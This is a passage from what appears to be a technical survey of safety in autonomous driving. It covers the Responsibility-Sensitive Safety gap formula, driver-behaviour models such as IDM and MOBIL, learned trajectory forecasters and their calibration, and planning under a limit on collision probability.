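When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, if the front car brakes no harder than b_f and doesn't reverse. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, points out that a proper response can make the ride uncomfortable and use more fuel.

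The formula also assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car might. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² might be following a lorry travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at only 5 m/s². With no response time, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the car needs about 4 metres because it is still moving faster than the lorry for the first 1.7 seconds of braking. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, handles such cases by computing two minimum distances and using the larger.

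For cars approaching each other in the same lane, the safe distance is the sum of both cars' response and braking distances. This distance is about 131 metres in the example with braking at 4 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rules for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

If the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer applies. If the ego car keeps the 22-metre gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the ego car hits it at about 7.7 metres per second (28 km/h) in the worst case the formula allows. Overestimating the ego car's own braking can be worse. If a wet road limits the ego car to braking at 4 m/s² instead of 6 while the front car still manages 8, the ego car hits it at about 12 metres per second. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that a change in conditions can create danger even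 when every car follows the rules. It also says that people would be unlikely to want a car that always kept the distance it needs on an icy hill.

### Choosing the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that assuming the car ahead could stop instantly would mean treating it as a stationary object, which would prevent normal traffic. They also reject a rule that the ego car must never make anyone else adjust their speed, because the ego car would then have to wait for very large gaps before changing lanes. They want regulators to set reasonable values for these assumptions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says these values set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

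In 2022, the standards body IEEE published a standard with a minimum set of these assumptions, covering behaviour that a developer should reasonably foresee. IEEE (2026) reports a guide from April 2025 on applying the standard and an amendment from May 2026 that adds scenarios and types of road user.

One way to choose values is to match an existing driving rule. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) matched the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. With a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the formula gives about 48 metres at 100 km/h.

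Many people follow more closely than such rules allow. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined over 14 million data points from Waymo's recordings and found that just over half of drivers strictly kept the safety distance set by its rule. If a self-driving car always keeps such a distance, other drivers may move into the gap, forcing it to drop back again.

The values matter most when the ego car pulls in front of someone, because the rear car in the formula then has a human driver. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) collects published braking values from about 2 metres per second squared, for a "reasonable foreseeable" deceleration, to 6.5 in an emergency. With the other values from the worked example, the ego car would need to leave 95 metres at the lower braking value and 19 metres at the higher. The 95-metre gap would make merging into busy traffic almost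 impossible. Both gaps assume a half-second response, which is fast for a person.

*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting vehicle movements, estimates acceleration and braking limits from recent recorded trajectories. It allows for differences in road conditions and driving style, so its assumptions are less cautious than fixed limits. But ordinary traffic contains few emergency stops, so the hardest braking in the data may be much gentler than a frightened driver's.

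Changing the assumptions about the ego car itself is a safer way to shorten the gap. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) calls the original RSS distance too conservative and tests a modified version on recorded freeway driving from Shanghai. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes the modified formula as replacing the maximum acceleration during the response time with the car's own recent acceleration, and adding a gap for when the cars have stopped. For a car at a steady speed, the recent acceleration is zero, which shortens the 40.4-metre gap to 35 metres before the standstill gap is added. The change doesn't reduce safety if the controller can ensure that the car doesn't accelerate during the response time.

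### What the limits do to traffic flow

A longer following distance reduces the number of cars that a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 20 metres per second, a lane can carry at most about 1,590 cars an hour with the 40.4-metre gap and about 2,670 with the 22-metre gap. The gaps differ only because the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared in the first case and 6 in the second.

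*Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) reports a similar drawback in simulated traffic. In the researchers' earlier work, planning for the hardest possible braking by the car ahead greatly reduced road capacity until most cars were automated and connected by radio. In the later work, they instead limited the probability of getting too close (a chance constraint), and capacity improved once enough cars were connected.

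More recent tests show caution in a complete driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* tested how Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, follows another car. It had no collisions in 120 runs, but every following gap fell in the most conservative category. It typically began to move 2 seconds after the car in front, so in a line of ten cars using the system, the last would start about 18 seconds after the first. It also stopped about 7.5 metres behind the car in front, whether that car had braked gently or hard. The test doesn't separate the effect of worst-case assumptions from other causes, such as slow detection.

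Short gaps can also endanger people in the car behind. Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, argues that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety in traffic that includes human drivers. Qi instead proposes that the automated car keep an extra gap and prepare to brake moderately, to compensate for human errors. The extra gap lets the car slow down less sharply, which gives an inattentive driver behind it more time to respond.

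### Ruling out illegal or unlikely behaviour

Traffic rules can make a reachable set much smaller. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses the example of a road where overtaking is forbidden. The method first computes everywhere a car could go, then removes both the illegal positions and those the car could reach only by breaking the rule on the way.

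If a driver overtakes anyway, the ego car has no guarantee against that manoeuvre. Once the software detects the violation, it can stop assuming that this driver will obey the rule, but the ego car may already be somewhere it cannot leave in time.

Another approach narrows the limits to suit a particular driver. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* replaces the full range of controls with an estimated range. The oncoming driver in the earlier example could be anywhere along 22.5 metres of road after three seconds. If the software assumes that this driver will accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, that stretch shrinks to 9 metres. The guarantee then fails if a driver who has been gentle so far suddenly brakes hard.

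A driver model can also exclude very unlikely actions. In a noisily rational model, for example, actions that serve the driver's goal better are exponentially more likely, so the software can ignore any action below a chosen probability and guard against the rest. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a learned predictor and a model of strategic driving to adjust the caution of a Hamilton-Jacobi analysis as events unfolded. On real driving data, this made the analysis less cautious but no worse at verifying safety, provided its assumptions about people were reasonable.

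Rare actions add up over many encounters. If the excluded actions have a combined probability of 0.1% per encounter, and the ego car meets 500 drivers a day, it will encounter an excluded action once every two days on average. Most of these actions will not cause a crash, but the proof does not cover any of them. If the model underestimates how often they happen, the risk is greater than the chosen threshold implies.

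To compare methods that shrink the predicted region, *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) measures how much of the other car's actual movement the region covers and how large the region is. A method can always improve coverage by marking more road as occupied, so a high coverage figure means little without the region's size.

Ge and colleagues give the planner an adjustable caution level, α, between 0 and 1, which avoids a sharp cutoff. The planner minimises the average penalty over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Suppose that merging has a penalty of 1 if the other driver makes room, which is 95% likely, and 21 if the driver blocks the way. Waiting has a penalty of 5. With α at 0, the planner averages over all outcomes, so merging has an average penalty of 2 and the planner merges. With α at 0.9, it averages over only the worst tenth of outcomes. The other driver blocks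 the way in half of these, so the average penalty for merging is 11 and the planner waits.

At this setting, the planner also allows for the possibility that the driver model has understated the probability of any outcome by up to a factor of ten. As α approaches 1, the planner nearly guards against the worst outcome in the model, but it still ignores any outcome the model gives zero probability.

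## Predicting drivers and knowing when the prediction is wrong

A predictor estimates what a driver is likely to do, so that the planner can leave a large margin only where it needs one. Some predictors use hand-written traffic rules, some assume that drivers usually pick the better option, and others are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. All of them are sometimes wrong, so the software also needs to detect when a driver isn't behaving as predicted.

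### Rules for following and changing lanes

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) calculates how hard a driver will accelerate or brake behind another car. Its inputs are the driver's speed v, the gap g to the car in front, and the closing speed Δv, which is how much faster the driver is going than that car. Sunberg and Kochenderfer used it for their simulated freeway traffic:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (g* ÷ g)²]

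g* = g₀ + Tv + vΔv ÷ (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and g* is the gap the driver wants. That gap is the sum of a standstill distance g₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and extra room when the driver is closing in on the car ahead. The driver's maximum acceleration is a, and the comfortable braking rate is b. The exponent δ, usually 4, controls how acceleration fades as the driver nears the desired speed.

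A companion rule called MOBIL (Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane change) decides when the driver changes lanes. It first rejects any change that would make the new follower brake harder than a set limit. The driver then moves over if

driver's gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

Each gain is the change in that person's acceleration if the lane change happens. The politeness factor p is the weight that the driver gives to other people's gains and losses. Sunberg and Kochenderfer used these settings:

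| Setting | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 27.8 m/s | 33.3 m/s | 38.9 m/s |
| Time gap | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Standstill distance | 4 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 0.8 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Politeness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Braking limit for the new follower | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Threshold for changing lanes | 0.2 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

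Suppose a driver is 40 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 25 metres per second. With δ = 4, the timid driver brakes at 1.2 m/s², the normal driver brakes at 0.4 m/s², and the aggressive driver accelerates at 0.9 m/s². Suppose also that changing lanes would raise the driver's acceleration by 0.8 m/s², lower the new follower's by 0.9 and raise the old follower's by 0.1. The total is 0 for the timid driver, who stays in the lane even though the change passes the braking check. It is 0.4 for the normal driver and 0.8 for the aggressive driver, so both change lanes.

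Sunberg and Kochenderfer's software keeps up to 5,000 guesses of each driver's settings. At every step, it uses each guess to predict the driver's speed and lane, gives more weight to the guesses whose predictions were close, and draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights. If a guess led to the wrong lane prediction, the software cuts its weight by 95%.

The rules are quick to compute, but they leave out a lot of driver behaviour. In this simulation, drivers never abandon a lane change and always finish it exactly in the centre of the lane. Neither rule predicts whether an oncoming driver will turn at a junction. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested planners with wrong assumptions about how drivers' habits correlate, and performance did not fall abruptly. But the simulated drivers still followed IDM and MOBIL, so the test doesn't show how the planners would perform around a driver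 who follows neither.

### Drivers who usually pick the better option

The noisily rational model works for any manoeuvre that engineers can score. Its inputs are a list of possible actions and a value Q for each, which measures how well the action serves the driver's goal. Its output is a probability for each action:

P(action) ∝ exp(βQ)

The number β sets how reliably the driver picks the better action. Suppose an oncoming driver wants to get through the junction quickly, and that continuing has a value of −1 and slowing down has a value of −3:

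| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(βQ) for continuing | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| exp(βQ) for slowing | 0.223 | 0.0025 |
| Probability of continuing | 73% | 98% |
| Probability of slowing | 27% | 2% |

Each action's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the two exponentials. If β is zero, both actions are equally likely whatever their values.

The model fails when Q leaves out something the driver cares about. A driver who wants to wave the ego car through has a good reason to slow down, but this Q includes only the time lost. With β at 2, the model assigns this ordinary courtesy a probability of one in fifty, and a planner that relies on that prediction will wait for a car that is giving way.

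### Forecasts learned from recordings

A neural network can learn such patterns from recordings without anyone writing down what drivers want. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) describes a family of forecasters that Waymo trained on 447,000 hours of driving. The inputs are each road user's position, heading and speed over the last five seconds, plus the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. For each of eight road users, the network picks a small movement from a fixed list. It adds these movements to the history and repeats the process until the forecast covers 11 seconds.

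The picks are partly random, so each run produces a different future. To measure accuracy, the team ran the network 64 times and grouped the results into 12 representative trajectories for each road user, each with a probability. Because the network simulates all eight road users together, one simulated driver can respond to another. If a network forecasts each driver separately, six trajectories for each of three drivers give 216 combinations. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) points out that some of these combinations contain trajectories that contradict each other, for instance because two cars would collide.

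Researchers often compare forecasters on Argoverse 2, a set of 250,000 recorded scenes from six cities. The forecaster sees five seconds of each scene and predicts the next six. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, list results for leading systems, including these four:

| Forecaster | Final error of the single best guess | Final error of the closest of six trajectories | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
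| FRM | 5.93 m | 1.81 m | 29% |
| QCNet | 4.30 m | 1.29 m | 16% |
| DeMo | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 13% |
| DONUT | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 14% |

*HiMAP* (2026) defines a miss as a final error of more than 2 metres. In about one scene in seven, then, even the closest of DONUT's six trajectories ends more than 2 metres from where the road user went. Xu and colleagues' forecaster has a single-guess error of 4.08 metres.

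The closest-of-six figure overstates how useful the forecasts are, because the planner can't identify the closest one in advance. If it uses the most probable forecast, the expected error after six seconds is about 4 metres, nearly a car length.

The probabilities are also hard to learn, since each recording shows only one of the driver's possible actions. *Mode-as-Sequence* describes the usual training method, which corrects only the predicted trajectory closest to the recorded one. The network can then produce two nearly identical trajectories, both with high confidence, and miss a different manoeuvre that was just as plausible. To address this, the paper proposes generating the trajectories one after another, so that each takes account of those before it.

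### Why a smaller average error may not help

A forecaster's average error can hide large errors on rare manoeuvres. Suppose that 95 out of 100 oncoming drivers continue and five brake sharply. One forecaster is wrong by 0.5 metres for those who continue and by 6 metres for those who brake, an average of 0.78 metres. Another is wrong by 1 metre for those who continue and by 1.5 metres for those who brake, an average of 1.03 metres. The second forecaster has a worse average but is more useful to a planner if sharp braking causes the collisions.

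In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this kind of weakness in trained driving models, including some without a separate predictor. They trained simple classifiers on a network's internal signals to identify where it predicted nearby cars would be in one to four seconds. In simulated runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the other car became strong only about one second before impact. The training data was mostly uneventful driving, and more of it helped the networks ignore distant cars but didn't make them reliably pick out the dangerous one.

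Many prediction errors don't affect the ego car's decision. In the earlier left-turn example, the oncoming car covers 52.5 metres at a steady speed while the ego car turns. A 10-metre error in the forecast doesn't matter if the oncoming car starts 100 metres away, but if it starts 55 metres away, the same error could mean that it reaches the crossing point before the ego car has cleared it.

Jeon and colleagues edited the networks' internal forecasts to test whether they influence the planned path. In some cases they moved another car's predicted position into the ego car's path, and in others they corrected a mistaken forecast. The ego car's planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases across three models. Correcting a mistake often improved the plan, but sometimes the plan had been reasonable despite the wrong forecast. Only 34 cases involved correcting a mistake, so the result is better evidence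 that forecasts influence plans than of how often better forecasts would prevent a crash.

A forecast that ignores the ego car's influence can also be accurate on recorded data and wrong on the road. For example, a driver who kept a steady speed in the recording may brake if the ego car starts to turn. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this mismatch the dynamics gap.

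### Comparing forecasts with driving

Tran and colleagues ran eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where other road users responded to the ego car, and combined safety, speed and comfort into one driving score. Average error on recorded data did not correlate significantly with that score, but error measured while the ego car was driving correlated strongly with it. They calculated that the dynamics gap accounted for 77% of the mismatch with one planner and 70% with the other. Considering several trajectories instead of one also closed 70% of the mismatch for the first planner, so the two effects must overlap.

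Computing time also affected the scores. A rule that predicts every road user will keep a constant velocity took about a millisecond to run and scored 0.753 with the simulator at normal speed. A neural network that took 24 milliseconds scored 0.616. When the researchers ran the simulator 30 times slower, the network's score rose to 0.753, still below the rule's, which rose to 0.761. Almost all of the network's disadvantage at normal speed therefore came from its slowness.

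*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) used newer forecasters with two planners in 50 nuPlan scenes, chosen because the ego car and another road user had to interact. One planner used only the most probable forecast. The other made contingency plans, which share a first part and then branch for each thing the other driver may do.

| Forecaster | Average error (closest trajectory) | Single-forecast planner: score, collisions | Contingency planner: score, collisions | Contingency planner: average speed |
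|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 0.746, 6 | 0.881, 1 | 8.6 m/s |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654, 7 | 0.837, 3 | 8.2 m/s |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.697, 6 | 0.818, 4 | 8.4 m/s |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 0.697, 8 | 0.850, 1 | 8.2 m/s |
| Simple motion rules | 1.52 to 2.93 m | 0.697, 9 | 0.748, 2 | 7.9 m/s |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and slightly larger errors, yet with the contingency planner it had the best score of any real forecaster. However, the planner collided in only three fewer of the 50 scenes with MTR-Mini than with MTR. The comparison between planners is more convincing. When both planners received the same perfect forecasts, the single-forecast planner still collided in six scenes, so better prediction alone could not have prevented those collisions.

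Compared with the simple rules, perfect forecasts raised the contingency planner's average speed by about 9% and reduced its collisions from two to one. The learned forecasters gave it part of that speed gain. But it was slower than the single-forecast planner with every forecaster, so some of its extra safety required slower driving.

Some forecasts also kept switching between manoeuvres, which made the single-forecast planner drive jerkily. Bouzidi and colleagues think this explains the planner's poor scores with one family of forecasters, but Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between steady forecasts and good driving. The newer study replayed recorded traffic that did not respond to the ego car, so it could not measure the dynamics gap.

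Waymo's results are the main evidence that more accurate forecasting is associated with better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 versions of one design, with up to 118 million parameters, and then adapted models from this series to drive in simulation. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. They adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, so that none could do better just by being more cautious. As they used more computing power for training, forecast errors and driving failures both fell.

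They suggest that earlier studies found no such link because those studies compared systems that differed in many ways at once. That is plausible and fits the other results, since a lower error suggests better driving within one design but is a poor way to choose between designs. In Waymo's test, however, the same network forecast other drivers and planned for the ego car. The larger models may therefore have driven better because they had learned more about driving in general, and the test can't separate that effect from the effect of better forecasts of other drivers.

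Researchers have had more success with measures that score the ego car's plan directly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on two benchmarks. The first scores plans without running them in a responsive simulation, and the second runs them in one. Progress scores on the first benchmark had a correlation of 0.83 with driving scores on the second, compared with 0.45 for collision-avoidance scores. Progress predicted the driving score so well partly because the second benchmark penalises slow driving, and systems that put safety far ahead of progress lost points for driving slowly or running out of time.

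### Probabilities that match reality

A planner that weighs risks needs calibrated forecasts, whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 drivers a 10% chance of turning, about 100 should turn. If 200 do, the planner is taking twice the risk it calculated. If only 20 do, it is overestimating the risk and will wait more than it needs to.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 60% of oncoming cars over a year continue, 30% slow and 10% turn, a forecaster that assigns those probabilities to every car is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the planner distinguish one car from another. The planner also needs probabilities that move towards 0% or 100% as evidence about a particular car comes in.

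Calibration is hardest to check for the rare events that matter most. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of a dangerous swerve on each of 10,000 occasions, about ten swerves should occur, but chance alone would often produce anywhere from seven to thirteen. So 10,000 predictions are too few to distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one that is a quarter higher.

Cooke and colleagues warn that ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a common way to score forecasts may encourage this. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the formula that Argoverse 2 uses, which adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the closest trajectory. Suppose a driver will take one of three forecast paths, with true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A forecaster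 that assigns those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.400. It can lower that to 0.387 by assigning 61%, 35% and 4% instead, which overstates the chance of the first two paths and understates the chance of the third.

Engineers can correct for overconfidence after training. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past errors to draw bounds that should contain the true outcome a chosen share of the time.

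### When the model stops fitting the driver

Calibration describes a forecaster's performance over many drivers, but the ego car also has to detect whether its model fits the driver in front of it. With the noisily rational model, the software can check this by treating β as unknown. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) describes predictors that do this. If a person's actions make sense given the assumed goal, a high β becomes more probable. Otherwise, a low β becomes more probable and the forecast spreads over more possible actions.

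If the software considers β = 0 and β = 2 equally likely for the oncoming driver in the earlier example, it forecasts a 26% chance that the driver slows, the average of 50% under β = 0 and 2% under β = 2. If the driver then slows, Bayes' rule raises the probability of β = 0 from 50% to about 97%, because slowing is far more likely under β = 0. The forecast chance of slowing in the next moment rises to 48%. If the driver continues instead, the probability of β = 0 falls only to 34%, because continuing is fairly likely under both values.

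This approach saves time compared with always using a wide forecast, because the planner needs a large margin only around people whose behaviour the model can't explain. But a low β shows only that the model is wrong, not what the driver is doing. Here the driver may well be giving way, yet the wider forecast makes the ego car more hesitant. A model that included giving way as a possible goal would have recognised it and let the ego car go.

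### How long it takes to notice

Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the fastest time in which such a predictor could detect that its model was wrong. They treated the software's belief as something that a person's movements push up or down, and searched for the movements that would push it to the target soonest. (They also applied the method to a left turn, to work out how long a plan should allow for both of the other driver's options.)

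The detection test used a simulated pedestrian in a bookshop. The predictor modeled the pedestrian as heading for the door and initially gave β = 0 and β = 1 equal probability. It classified the model as wrong once the probability of β = 0 reached 90%. Across 1,010 starting positions, the fastest possible detection took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or two to six measurements at about one every 0.45 seconds.

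Detection was faster in the open space near the door, where the pedestrian could walk away from the door, than in a cramped corner, where every available path might have led to it. Detection also took longer when the predictor started with more confidence in its model.

These are best-case times because the calculation assumes the pedestrian moves in the most revealing way possible. The times will usually be longer for someone who isn't trying to be understood. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot must replan in less than the best-case time to react quickly enough, and that it should be more cautious where people have little room to move.

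Until the software detects that its forecast is wrong, the planner relies on a forecast that is too confident. At 15 metres per second, an oncoming car travels 13.5 metres during a detection delay of 0.9 seconds and 41 metres during a delay of 2.72 seconds. The longer delay would use up most of a 3.5-second left turn. So a car with a confidence-aware predictor still needs protection that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as a safety filter or a larger gap at the start.

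The exact times don't apply to roads, since the pedestrian walked at only 0.6 metres per second and a car's sensors take measurements more often. But slow cases can occur on roads for the same reason. Lanes restrict drivers much as shelves restrict shoppers, and until shortly before the junction, a driver who will turn can look just like one who will go straight.

The software's initial assumption can also slow its learning. In another test in the bookshop, the robot had to learn how much a person cared about staying clear of obstacles compared with reaching a goal. When it initially assumed that people mostly avoid obstacles, it needed about 4.7 seconds, even in the best case, to learn that someone mainly wanted to reach the goal. With a different initial assumption, it could learn any preference in under 2.2 seconds.

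### Unfamiliar places and driving cultures

A model that predicts drivers accurately in one city may fail in another. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a model trained in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left, and then used in the Netherlands, where they drive on the right. A model trained on American streets full of cars might predict scooter traffic in Vietnam poorly. Bad weather, roadworks or an animal on the road can also cause prediction errors in the area where a model was trained.

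In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, a change of dataset raised prediction error less than a change in the kind of scene. They trained forecasters on four driving datasets and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan. Wayformer's average error rose from 0.50 to 0.57 metres, and to 0.87 metres in scenes where the ego car had to interact with another road user. This is weak evidence about how forecasters handle new driving cultures, because the training data included other recordings from some of nuPlan's cities.

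Forecasters can also depend on features of their training data that are irrelevant to good driving. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles from simulated scenes, which should have made driving easier, the ego car left the road more often and made less progress. Nearly all the training recordings contained other traffic, so the model had little training on empty roads. Training on more scenes reduced the problem.

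A car can detect an unfamiliar situation by comparing forecasts from several separately trained networks. They tend to agree on scenes like those in the training data and to differ elsewhere, so disagreement is a reason to slow down. But if they disagree about most of the traffic in a new city, the car will drive slowly everywhere until engineers collect local recordings and retrain the networks. A rule-based model is easier to adapt because it has only a few settings per driver. Its range from timid to aggressive must still include the local drivers. In a city where most drivers keep a gap of less than a second, the "aggressive" setting in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's table would be too cautious to describe an ordinary driver.

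## Planning with a limit on the probability of a collision

A planner needs a limit on risk even when its forecasts are well calibrated. A chance constraint sets this limit by requiring a plan's probability of collision to stay below a chosen value, ε. The planner then picks the fastest or smoothest plan that meets the constraint. Unlike a planner that guards against worst-case sets, it may ignore some possible behaviour, as long as the total probability of the ignored behaviour is small enough.

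### From a forecast to a clearance

The calculation is simplest if the forecast of the other car's position is Gaussian, meaning a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation σ. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, give the standard formula. Along the line between the ego car and the other car's expected position, the two must be separated by at least

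distance = r + zσ

Here r is the distance at which the vehicles would touch, and z is chosen so that a normally distributed variable has probability ε of being more than z standard deviations above its mean.

In the earlier left-turn example, an oncoming car at a steady 15 metres per second covers 52.5 metres while the ego car turns. Suppose the forecast for the end of the turn is centred on that distance, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. Ignoring the cars' lengths as before, and using the same formula for waiting time, the limits work out as follows:

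| Permitted risk | z | Extra clearance | Gap needed | Mean wait (720 cars/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 6.6 m | 3.9 s | 2.1 s |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 12.4 m | 4.3 s | 2.5 s |
| One in ten million | 5.20 | 20.8 m | 4.9 s | 3.4 s |

Reducing the permitted risk by a factor of 500,000 adds only 1.3 seconds to the wait, because the tails of the bell curve thin out very quickly. If real drivers do surprising things more often than the curve implies, the extra 20.8 metres gives much less protection than the table indicates.

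Limiting the probability of a collision saves more time over worst-case planning when the forecast is narrower. At a 0.1% limit, the planner adds about as much clearance as the earlier worst-case planner, which added 12.25 metres in case the oncoming driver accelerated. If better prediction halves the forecast's standard deviation, the extra clearance at that limit falls to 6.2 metres.

### How risk adds up over a plan

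Each limit in the table applies to a single moment, so the probability of a collision over a whole plan can exceed it. De Groot and colleagues simulated a small robot moving among four pedestrians, with plans that covered 4 seconds in 20 steps. The planner had the exact probabilities of the pedestrians' movements. With a limit of 5% at each step, it sometimes chose a plan with a 12.7% chance of a collision.

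The usual remedy relies on Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total within 5%, the planner can allow 0.25% at each of the 20 steps. With eight pedestrians, it must divide each step's 0.25% among them, which leaves about 0.03% per pedestrian per step. This raises z from 1.64 to 3.42, which more than doubles the extra clearance.

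The sum is usually much higher than the real risk because it counts the same collision several times. Suppose there is a 1% chance that another car drifts into the ego car's path and stays there for ten time steps. The sum is 10%, although the chance of a collision is 1%. If the planner uses steps half as long, the sum becomes 20%.

Adding up the probabilities of a collision at each time step can overstate the total risk, because the same possible collision is counted at several steps. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, measured this error for a simulated car steering past fixed obstacles with imperfect sensors and controls. In 50 plans with an average real risk of 3.2%, the sum was too high by an average of 48 percentage points. In 100 riskier plans, the sum averaged more than 300%, which is impossible for a probability.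 Longer time steps reduce the double counting, but then the planner can miss a collision between two steps.

Their own method counts only the probability of newly entering a collision during each interval. On the same 50 plans, its estimates were too high by an average of 0.6 percentage points, but it noticeably underestimated the risk in 14% of them.

De Groot and colleagues limited the risk of the whole plan directly. Their software draws 1,237 possible futures, each with a complete path for every pedestrian, and looks for a plan that avoids practically all of them. That many samples lets them state with 99% confidence that the plan's total risk is below 5%. With eight pedestrians, the results were:

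| Limit | Highest real risk of any plan | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per step and pedestrian | 23.1% | 11.8 s |
| 0.25% per step and pedestrian | 1.4% | 16.1 s |
| 0.03% per step and pedestrian | 0.16% | 18.3 s |
| 5% for the whole plan | 1.3% | 15.6 s |

Only the last two methods guarantee a total risk below 5%, and the whole-plan limit was 2.6 seconds faster. It still used only about a quarter of the permitted risk. With four pedestrians, it saved no time compared with a limit of 0.25% per step. De Groot and colleagues think this is because the robot replans often, so it carries out only the first few steps of each plan, for which the simpler method is accurate.

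In a harder test, pedestrians sometimes turned to cross the robot's path. The whole-plan method was about half a second faster than the method with the strictest per-step limit, but it had three collisions and the stricter method had none. The collisions happened when a pedestrian turned towards the robot and the planner could no longer find an acceptable plan, so the robot froze. A chance constraint therefore needs a fallback for when no plan meets the limit.

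### From one plan to many hours of driving

Risk also adds up from one plan to the next. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) consider a car with a risk of one in 1,000 in every 10-second plan. It would violate its safety condition about once every three hours. From US road statistics, they estimate that human drivers have a risk below one in ten million per 10 seconds, or less than one violation in 27,000 hours. They argue that self-driving cars need a limit of one in 100 million. The lowest limit they found in published work was one in 1,000, and several kinds of planner had been tested only at 1% or 5%.

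A violation may not lead to a crash, because the ego car and the other driver can both still brake after the other car leaves the region that the planner allowed for. But for a violation probability of 0.001 to become a crash probability of one in ten million, these protections would have to prevent a crash in all but one of every 10,000 violations.

### Whether a model can predict such rare events

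Cheng and colleagues tested common forecasting models on recordings of German motorway traffic. For each car in the test set, they found training recordings that began in nearly the same way and fitted a Gaussian to what those cars did next. They checked whether the test car stayed within the predicted bounds. They made the test easier by giving the model each car's target lane and by counting only errors in the first two seconds, because a real planner would soon replan.

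The Gaussian was reasonably accurate for probabilities of 1% and above but very inaccurate below that. Combining up to four Gaussians didn't help. Very strict bounds were also impractical, because a region extending five standard deviations reached into the neighbouring lanes.

Engineers can take bounds directly from the data instead of assuming a bell curve, but they then need enough examples of rare behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that the amount of data needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the event. They projected that accurate bounds at one in 100 million would require trillions of kilometres of driving. Everyone in the United States together drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) that Waymo reported in 2026 are thousands of times too few.

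Engineers often achieve very low failure rates by combining independent systems. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues doubt that errors in predicting human behaviour are independent. Two predictors trained on similar recordings will probably mispredict the same driver. Cheng and colleagues suggest relying on rules that people can be expected to follow, such as that a driver who slows to let someone merge won't then speed up to hit them.

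A limit of 1% or 0.1% is still useful, because engineers can check it against recorded driving and adjust it. They can't check a limit of one in ten million in the same way, so the clearance it produces depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

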